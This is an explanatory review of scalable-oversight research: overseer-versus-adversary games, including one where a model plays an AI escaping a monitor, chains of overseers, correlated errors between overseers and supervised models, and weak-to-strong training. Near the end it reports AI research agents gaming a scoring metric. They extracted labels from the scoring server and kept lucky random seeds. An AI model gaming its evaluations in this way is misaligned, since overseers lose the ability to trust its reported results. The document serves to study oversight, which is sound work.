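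Debate lasts three rounds, with the judge as the overseer and the debaters as the adversary. Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four datasets, covering common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions, stories and logic. Better models were better judges, but the debaters' ratings hardly changed with ability. Engels and colleagues consider this the most promising pattern of the four games, because greater ability mainly helps the overseer.

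Stronger models may be better at misleading a judge even though the line for debaters is flat. In each match, one model argues both sides before a judge model. A more capable debater model therefore makes both the liar and the opponent trying to expose the lie more skilful, and the two improvements seem roughly to cancel. This depends on the two copies of the model competing, as the experiment assumes. If they cooperated to mislead the judge, greater ability would help only the wrong side.

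In Backdoor Code, the adversary adds a hidden flaw to a working program, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one. The adversaries' ratings were lower than the overseers', but they rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' hardly rose. The adversaries' ratings rose because more capable models were better at producing flaws that worked. The overseer was no less likely to detect a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. The adversaries would eventually overtake the overseers if both trends continued, but their ratings should level off once models almost always produce a working flaw, unless they also get better at hiding flaws.

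In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the monitor trying to contain it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates and decides who wins. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, an online summary of the work by Engels and his co-authors, describes both roles as improving with general ability, with monitors improving faster and more consistently. The players' ratings depend heavily on the narrator's verdicts, which are one model's opinion of how fictional events would turn out. The researchers also revised the rules repeatedly to make escape harder, so the overall escape rate partly reflects those choices. The rules may have less effect on how quickly each role improves with ability, but nobody has checked this with another narrator.

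### A chain of overseers

If the capability gap is too wide for direct oversight, developers might cross it in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues divide the gap in general ability into equal steps, calculate the overseer's chance of success at each step, and multiply the chances together, because the whole chain fails if any step fails.

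In one of their examples, ratings in both roles rise by one point for each point of general ability. The target is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, but its rating as adversary is only 300 points above the first overseer's rating as overseer. An adversary with the first overseer's general ability would be rated 500 points below the target, and so 200 points below the overseer, which means the game favours overseers when the two sides are equally able.

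With *n* steps, each adversary is 500/*n* points above its overseer in general ability. Subtracting the 200-point advantage gives the rating gap at each step. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

*P* = (1 + 10^((500/*n* − 200)/400))^(−*n*)

| Steps | Adversary's lead at each step | Overseer's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15.1% | 15.1% |
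| 2 | 50 points | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 points | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 10 | −150 points | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Splitting the gap in two nearly triples the overseer's chance of success at each step, which slightly more than makes up for having to succeed twice. A third step raises that chance from 43% to 55%, which isn't enough to make up for having to succeed three times. Adding more steps brings the chance at each one closer to 76%, the overseer's chance against an equally able adversary, but never above it, and the overseer has to succeed at every added step.

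Nesting helps only if the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally able. Otherwise, the overseer's chance of winning each step is at most 50%, and Engels and colleagues found that a single step is best. In some of the cases they calculated where the game strongly favours the overseer, using the best number of steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. When the overseer's advantage is extreme, the best number of steps approaches the general gap multiplied by ln 10 and divided by 400, which is about nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points.

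Nested oversight becomes easier if the gap in general ability grows while the target's lead in the game stays at 300 points. If a target needs 1,000 extra points of general ability to gain that lead, the game suits adversaries badly, so the intermediate models are weak opponents for one another. In practice a developer can't widen one gap and hold the other fixed, so this result is a reason to choose tasks that favour the overseer, not to build a more capable target.

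The calculation considers only equal steps. Unequal steps might do better, so under the model's other assumptions the results are a lower bound on what nesting could achieve.

### Estimates at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied the same calculation to the fitted lines for their four games, using whichever number of steps gave the best result. The NeurIPS version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives the estimates below for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

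| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Adversary's rating as ability rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Nearly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises faster | Rises more slowly | 9.4% |

The Wargames estimate is close to the 9.1% from the Elo formula, but this is a coincidence. The formula's 400 points are a gap in playing strength in one game, while the 400 points here are a gap in general ability. The resulting gap in playing strength varies by game, depending on the slopes and on which role the game favours.

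Debate scores much higher than the other games, but the raw percentages overstate its safety because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. An estimate of 51.7% means that the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. A fairer comparison would subtract what each overseer could score by guessing.

Villagers in Mafia who ignored the conversation and drew lots to decide whom to vote out would win more often than the estimated 13.5%. If the game begins with a killing, five players remain at the first vote and three at the second, so the villagers' chance of removing the mafioso is 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3), or about 47%. If the game begins with a vote, the chance is 1/6 + (5/6 × 1/4), or about 38%. Engels and colleagues' claim that random players almost never win the other three games is therefore hard to accept for Mafia. A very persuasive mafioso might make villagers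 do worse than chance, but villagers who knew they were outmatched could stop listening. The fitted line does not account for this option, so the Mafia estimate is probably too pessimistic as a forecast of what a sensible overseer could achieve.

Estimated success is lower at larger gaps. According to the online summary, it falls to about zero once the gap reaches roughly 1,000 points, but in the paper the figure for Debate levels off near 50%.

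Engels and colleagues hope that similar estimates from more realistic settings could eventually measure the risk of losing control of a very capable AI, though their present figures are far too uncertain for this. Because developers would have to succeed repeatedly, the researchers also calculate how long control would last if any failure were permanent. With a 10% chance of failure in each round, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven rounds, and with a 1% chance it does so after 69, so a protocol that usually works may still be inadequate.

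### Beyond the tested range

The table's figures are for a gap of 400 points, but the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were 274 points apart, so every figure comes from extending the fitted lines. Engels and colleagues also assumed for these estimates that neither role would reach a ceiling, although both roles reached one within the tested range in the counting game.

An unexpected ceiling could change the estimates in either direction. If the overseers' ratings stopped rising while the adversaries' kept rising, the later steps of a chain would be much harder than the lines predict. If the adversaries reached their ceiling first, as they might in Backdoor Code, oversight would be easier than predicted. Results from 14 models available in early 2025 can't show which will happen with much more capable ones.

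Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, give a concrete example of a formula that becomes less reliable at the extremes. They reduced Mafia to one conversation among a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who must decide which of them to believe. Ten models played 14,000 games. Costa and Vicente found that the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, roughly follows

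ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v*(*m* − *d*)

where *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. When they predicted the results of combinations that they had left out of the fit, their squared error was 77% lower than if they had predicted 50% every time. The largest errors came where the formula gave the mafioso a very high chance of winning. The Elo formula differs from theirs, so its errors needn't follow the same pattern. But forecasts of oversight across a wide gap also concern cases where the adversary is strongly favoured, and good predictions for evenly matched models are limited evidence about those.

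The small game also rates honest and dishonest speakers separately, whereas the Debate ratings combine the two skills. The villager is in much the same position as a judge hearing one honest and one dishonest debater, so the separate ratings make it possible to see when oversight fails because the honest side argues badly. In 70% of its games, Llama 3.1 8B, the worst detective, never revealed its role. A villager who lost one of those games had little chance to detect anything.

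### Chat ratings as a measure of ability

All the slopes depend on Chatbot Arena scores, which measure how much people like a model's replies. A model can gain points by writing in a style that voters prefer, without getting better at reasoning. In the counting game, a few models with low scores played surprisingly well, and Engels and colleagues think the ratings may be the reason.

Companies can also influence the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points, more than a third of the range of scores in the oversight experiment. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the paper covers, and 11 of the 14 models in the oversight experiment came from Meta or Google. This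 doesn't show that those models had inflated scores, but errors of that size would matter. Random errors in the general ratings tend to make fitted slopes too shallow, and errors that favour particular developers could make them too shallow or too steep.

Even a perfect measure of general ability might predict performance in particular roles badly. Of the ten models that Costa and Vicente tested, the small Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, identifying the mafioso in 85.7% of games. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model in general, managed 50.6%, about the same as a coin toss, and ranked below Llama 3.1 8B. In one game, it wrote that the detective's certainty was compelling and that it was leaning towards believing the accusation, then voted against the detective. An overseer chosen for its general rating could therefore be far worse at overseeing than a fitted line suggests.

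Some games match a general ranking more closely than others. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on a collection of games, both overall and for each type of game. Six games with hidden roles, the type that Mafia belongs to, reproduced the overall ranking by themselves, though some agreement was to be expected because those games had a large influence on that ranking. Games in which players choose moves from a table of payoffs produced a different order, with the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 in second place and the 12-billion-parameter version last. How well a general rating predicts skill therefore seems to depend on the game, so a developer can infer little about a task such as reviewing research from a slope measured in Mafia or Debate.

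### Prompted adversaries

The adversaries in all four games were ordinary models prompted to deceive. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. Training against an overseer might teach an adversary tactics that it would not produce on request, but the researchers could not train many of the models because the developers had not released them.

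Safety training may also have weakened the adversaries, as Kenton and colleagues suspected of their dishonest debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out. Other models may have played but held back, so a low adversary rating could mean that a model was either unable or unwilling to deceive. If developers train their more capable models more thoroughly against deception, the adversaries' slopes will look shallower than those of models trying to win. A forecast based on those slopes would be too optimistic about a model pursuing its own aim.

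The overseers also had the advantage of knowing what kind of threat to look for, which they would often lack in practice. In Mafia, the villagers know that exactly one player is lying and that they have to find that player. Someone overseeing a working AI system may go through thousands of honest outputs before meeting a deceptive one. Too much suspicion would make the system useless, and the Mafia score doesn't account for this.

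### Links that no experiment joined

The experiments tested only single encounters between an overseer and an adversary. The results for nested oversight, in which a model that has been overseen goes on to supervise another, were calculated from these separate games. Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next.

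Dependence between steps could raise or lower the chain's success rate. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 42.9% of the time, so the chain succeeds 18.4% of the time if the steps are independent. If a common factor, such as an easy task, made both steps succeed or fail together, the chain could succeed up to 42.9% of the time. But if the first overseer approves a model with a subtle fault, that model may be worse at overseeing the next one than its rating predicts. The chain could then succeed less than 18.4% of the time, even if each overseer performed as expected when tested alone.

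Defeating an adversary in these games doesn't make it trustworthy. Villagers who vote out the mafioso have identified a deceptive model, but they haven't changed it. A reviewer who finds a hidden flaw in a program has good reason not to let its author review the next one. For nested oversight to work, developers would have to use what the overseer found to correct the stronger model, then establish that the correction had worked before giving that model authority over another. The win rates don't include the chance that this correction fails.

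## Overseers that share the supervised model's mistakes

A win rate measures how often an overseer catches a stronger model, but not which errors the overseer misses. A second overseer adds little if it misses the same errors.

### Errors that both overseers miss

Suppose two overseers each assess 100 false claims, and each wrongly accepts 20 of them. If their errors are independent, they will both accept about 4 of the same claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, they will both accept about 8. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this:

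P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the overseers' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In the example, the part before the plus sign is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and correlation adds 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4, which is another 0.04.

Here, even a correlation of 0.25 doubles the number of errors that nobody catches. Overseers with that correlation would each have to cut their error rate from 20% to about 12% to match the independent pair.

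Two overseers' error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, put only loose limits on the joint error, which is how often both are wrong about the same claim. It is at most the smaller of the two rates and at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both overseers could be wrong on between 0% and 5% of claims. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.5%.

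The formula also applies when an overseer answers each question itself and compares its answer with the supervised model's. But if a question has more than two options, the overseer and the model can give different wrong answers, and their disagreement still shows that something needs checking. How often they give the same wrong answer matters most for oversight.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is a poor guide to this, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that corrects for accuracy, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

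CAPA = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

Here *c*obs is the observed agreement. For each question, it is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it gives the options. The other quantity, *c*exp, is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. When every question has *k* options, it is

*c*exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1)

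where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Dividing by *k* − 1 reflects an assumption that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and the maximum is 1.

In a hypothetical example, two pairs of models answer questions with four options each, and every model puts all its probability on one option. In the first pair, each model is 90% accurate and the two are independent. In the second pair, each model is 80% accurate. Out of 100 questions, the models in the second pair are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 8 of those 10.

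| | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pair, 90% accurate | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0 |
| Similar pair, 80% accurate | 78.0% | 65.3% | 0.37 |

The independent pair agrees more often, but only the other pair shares more mistakes than chance would produce.

CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Two identical models that always gave one of two options a 60% probability would score at most 0.04, although their predictions would never differ. Goel and colleagues found the same trends with other measures of similarity, so confidence probably doesn't explain their main results.

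### Similar judges and similar teachers

Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that Gemini judges favoured text from their own model family. Goel and colleagues tested for a broader bias by having nine models mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, so the researchers could measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Similar models were often more accurate too, but marks still correlated with similarity after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

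For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). But this comparison may exaggerate the bias. The Qwen2.5 models did unusually well when they wrote out their answers, so some of the apparent favouritism may have been the judge correctly accepting better answers.

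In weak-to-strong training, the strong student has less to learn from a weak teacher whose knowledge overlaps with its own. Goel and colleagues trained three stronger models on labels from four weaker ones across 15 language tasks. The students gained most on the tasks where they were least similar to their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

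The students also learned some things that correct labels had not taught the same strong model. After training on ground truth, that model got some questions wrong that the teacher got right. Students trained on the teacher's labels answered 42% of these correctly. Some of that may be chance, since training a model twice can change its answers to borderline questions.

Both results suggest that developers should want overseers that differ from the models they supervise, but such overseers may become harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. On both benchmarks tested, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. These results don't prove that similarity causes poor oversight, because the researchers could not make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

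### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure that ignores confidence. It counts how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

Two of their datasets came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. On Helm, run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were strongly correlated.

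Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature added to the agreement on wrong answers.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | not available | +7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

Accuracy mattered far more than a shared company on Helm, while company and architecture mattered more on Hugging Face. For the CV ratings, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from zero.

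These shared mistakes distort the verdicts of a judge that grades against its own answers. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer if it got the question wrong. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In scalable oversight the supervised model is usually more accurate than the judge, so such a judge would reject many of the model's correct answers and still accept the errors they shared.

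### Similar models or hard questions?

Exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and two models with nothing in common could both choose them. Random choice among the wrong options may therefore be a poor standard for independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives every answer option its own difficulty. The correlations found by the earlier methods shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

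But this correction can hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated, although the models probably have much of their design and training in common. The method had treated the questions they tended to get wrong together as hard questions. As the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They conclude that the Helm data can't show which explanation is right.

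Kohli avoided this circularity in the panel of nine judges described earlier by measuring a question's difficulty from disagreement among 100 human annotators. With three levels of difficulty, this measure explained about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent votes. A finer scale explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. This suggests that the models had something in common beyond the difficulty of the questions, though the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

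When the overseer and the supervised model make the same error, it goes uncaught, and what a developer can do about it depends on the cause. If some questions are hard for every model, switching to another overseer of similar ability won't help much. In the extreme case where questions differ only in difficulty, a weaker overseer fails every question that the stronger model fails. It could then catch errors only where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

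### A minimum that needs no answer key

All of these measurements need correct answers, which a developer overseeing difficult work may not have. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish a minimum rate of shared error without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they are both wrong about whichever one is false.

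One such pair consists of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Imagine 100 pairs like this, where two models both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the method certifies a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false claim. That model is wrong but consistent, so the verdicts don't prove a shared error. Gorbett and colleagues show that certifying a higher minimum from the verdicts requires assumptions about which claims are true.

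The researchers tested this on 15 open models from five families. On the datasets that allowed such pairs, the minimum covered 71% to 98% of the errors that two models' text answers shared. Much of that coverage came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for this, the minimum covered 30% to 78% on three of the four datasets. A model trained to answer consistently would rarely contradict itself, so the method might certify almost no shared errors even if the model had many in common with its overseer. The guarantee also fails if a pair is badly worded, so that both claims are true or neither is.

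### Reading activations instead of answers

Models that give similar answers might still differ internally, so Gorbett and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. They compared two models' probes with the same models' text answers, adjusting the text answers so that both methods accepted equally many claims. False agreement, the share of false claims that both models accepted, was 13.3% with text answers and 9.1% with probes.

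| | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra false agreement from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Average correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers. The comparison also favoured the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but didn't train the models this way before asking for text answers.

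The same calculation explains why pairing models from different families helped so little. With the type of probe used in the table, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of that rise came from two families that each had a single, less accurate model. Without those families, false agreement with the second type of probe was 8.4% both within and across families.

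Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring each candidate pair's accuracy and shared errors on material like the work the overseer will check. The models in their study judged fixed claims, and the researchers warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another has written.

### Same model, same vendor, different vendor

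*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested what happens when a developer deliberately replaces one model with another, which comparisons of existing models can't show. The experiment had three arms of 6,000 retail and finance tasks each. In every task, one AI agent passed its work to a second, and ordinary code checked whether each had followed its rules on matters such as refunds and transaction limits. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model in one arm, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B in another, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the third.

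| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, when either does | Second fails, when first does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39% | 37% | 90% | 92% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39% | 51% | 74% | 97% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 38% | 37% | 79% | 87% | 107 |

With two copies of the same model, both agents failed on 36% of tasks, compared with 15% if their failures had been independent.

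When the first agent failed a task, Ministral nearly always failed it too. Ministral still looks more independent than Gemma when overlap is measured as the share of tasks that both it and the first agent failed, out of all tasks that at least one of them failed. Ministral was a weaker model and failed more often on tasks that the first agent had completed correctly, which lowers this share without making Ministral any better at avoiding the first agent's failures.

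The odds ratio accounts for such differences in failure rates. It compares the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed with the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded, and a value of 1 means no link. By this measure, using a different model clearly weakened the link, but the difference between Ministral and Gemma was not significant. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data. Their preregistered measure also showed a weaker link with Gemma than with a second copy of Mistral Small.

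Some of the shared failures probably happened because the second agent received bad work, but that can't explain all of them. In two smaller experiments where the agents worked separately, copies of one model still failed together more often than different models. One of these experiments included a pair of Mistral Small agents that stayed the same in every arm. That pair's shared failures did not change significantly between arms, so differences in the tasks or servers are unlikely to have caused the main result.

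### What a change of vendor establishes

The vendor may still matter. The experiment included only one replacement from each vendor, and the odds ratio was slightly lower with Gemma than with Ministral in all three set-ups, although the difference was significant in only one. The agents also completed tasks rather than checking each other's work, so the study did not directly measure how many errors an overseer would catch.

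A developer who uses an overseer from a different vendor can usually be confident that it isn't a copy of the supervised model, but the two may still make many of the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public text and may build their models from the same base or distil them from a common source. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

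Other comparisons of models from different companies also find correlated errors, but the strength of the correlation varies. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs on 41 questions and found an average correlation of 0.43, which fell to 0.21 under revised scoring. Mistakes in an answer key can produce correlated errors, because good models are all marked wrong on the same question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

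All these figures describe ordinary mistakes. Models from different vendors might be less likely than two copies of one model to share a hidden aim or help each other conceal something, but these experiments did not test this.

Replacing an overseer with a more independent one also changes the error rate, and a higher error rate can cancel the benefit of greater independence. The two overseers that are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, are both wrong 8% of the time. If a developer replaces one of them with an overseer that is wrong 35% of the time, and the correlation falls to 0.1, both are wrong 8.9% of the time.

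A weak overseer can look independent even when it is useless. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and its overseer gets 50 wrong, including all of those 20. Their errors have a correlation of only 0.5, but the overseer catches none of the model's mistakes by comparing answers.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need overseers that are equally accurate but share different numbers of errors with the supervised model. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run such a comparison. It may be especially hard to run with the most capable models, since accurate models tend to make similar mistakes and the few questions they still get wrong may be hard for all of them.

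## Stronger models trained on weaker models' labels

In weak-to-strong training, the weaker supervisor writes the labels that the stronger model learns from, rather than checking the stronger model's answers one by one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI devised the usual test of this in 2023.

### Teacher, student and ceiling

Their test compares three scores: that of a small teacher trained on correct labels, that of a larger student trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling, which the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Together they give the performance gap recovered (PGR):

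PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 67%, the PGR is 7/30, or 0.23. A student that copied its teacher, errors included, would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1. A student that did worse than its teacher would score below 0.

The students almost always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near 0 with the smallest teachers. Results were worst for predicting which ChatGPT replies people preferred, where PGR was usually about 0.1. This task is the closest to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new methods.

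The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues reduced this copying on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

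For chess, they tried a chain in which each model labelled examples for a somewhat larger one. This resembles the chain of overseers whose success Engels and colleagues calculated, except that the models pass on labels instead of trying to catch an adversary. Adding two intermediate models improved the final student's PGR, especially when the student was large. The chain helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on chat preferences.

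### Narrow gaps and untrained students

PGR becomes unstable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a student that improves from 61% to 62% raises its PGR from 0.5 to 1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case on product reviews. The teacher scored 69.7%, the ceiling was 71.3% and one method's student scored 66.3%. The student was only a few points below its teacher, but its PGR was −2.18.

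A high PGR also doesn't prove that the student learned much from the teacher, because a strong model may outperform the teacher before training on its labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a teacher that scored 52.6% on multiple-choice questions. Their largest student scored 79.4% before training and 87.0% after training on correct labels. By the formula above, the student would already have a PGR of 0.78 before training. The paper therefore measures progress from the student's initial score instead of the teacher's score.

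### Why future models may be harder to teach

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated the errors of a small teacher model. Models trained on human text get a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, so a superhuman model trained on human labels could learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it has a better one. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting their teacher, and the larger students copied fewer of its errors than the smaller ones did.

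They also warn that the student may have seen similar tasks during pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. That text almost certainly contained simple science questions like those in one of the tests. Weak labels may be enough to draw out knowledge that the student has already seen people use, but not knowledge that no one has written down. In a small check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label pictures for a model that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so familiarity with labelled examples can't explain every success.

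More recent work also suggests that pretraining matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models learned to generalise from weak supervision in mathematics and science but not on graph problems, while Meta's Llama models failed in all three areas. The paper's explanation is that Qwen's pretraining suited mathematics and science unusually well.

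### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways of training on weak labels. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The task was again to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

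Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours in total. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their results and code. They could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and the search cost about $18,000.

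The agents did far better than the people, but the comparison favoured the agents. They could invent new methods and had many more hours to try them, while the people were tuning existing ones. Varied starting points also helped the agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result.

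Many of the methods tried to detect wrong weak labels. One kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representations, and scored 0.75. Another trained the student on the teacher's most confident labels before adding the rest, and scored 0.68. A more elaborate method, which scored 0.93, rewarded the student for preferring the same reply when the order of the two replies was swapped.

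### Mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double the best human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker for code.

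They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people found helpful. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its score in the search as 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tested on the production system.

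The method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and, in those cases, relies more on the strong model's initial preference. Wen and colleagues found that the production model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they measured those preferences badly, because they only had the model choose A or B in a single word. Letting it reason first might have given a clearer signal. One trial of one method can't rule out poor measurement, but it shows that a large gain on small models may disappear on a production model.

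### Ways to raise the score without better teaching

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without learning from a weak teacher. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those models were most often right. They also learned whether the code worked by running it on tests they had written.

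Other tricks exploited the scoring server. Agents took the five examples they were least sure about, changed one prediction at a time and worked out each correct label from whether PGR rose. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method many times with different random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers chose chat preferences for the main search because that task was harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and code to test whether the methods transferred.

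### Overfitting through repeated search

Even without cheating, picking the best of many methods by their scores on one test makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 100 methods all produce students exactly as good as their teacher, so their true PGR is 0. On a test of 2,000 questions, chance typically moves a student's accuracy by about one point. If the ceiling is 10 points above the teacher, each point adds 0.1 to PGR, and the luckiest method will score about 0.25. If the ceiling is 30 points above the teacher, the luckiest will score about 0.08. The real effect would be smaller, because students tested on the same questions share some of this chance error.

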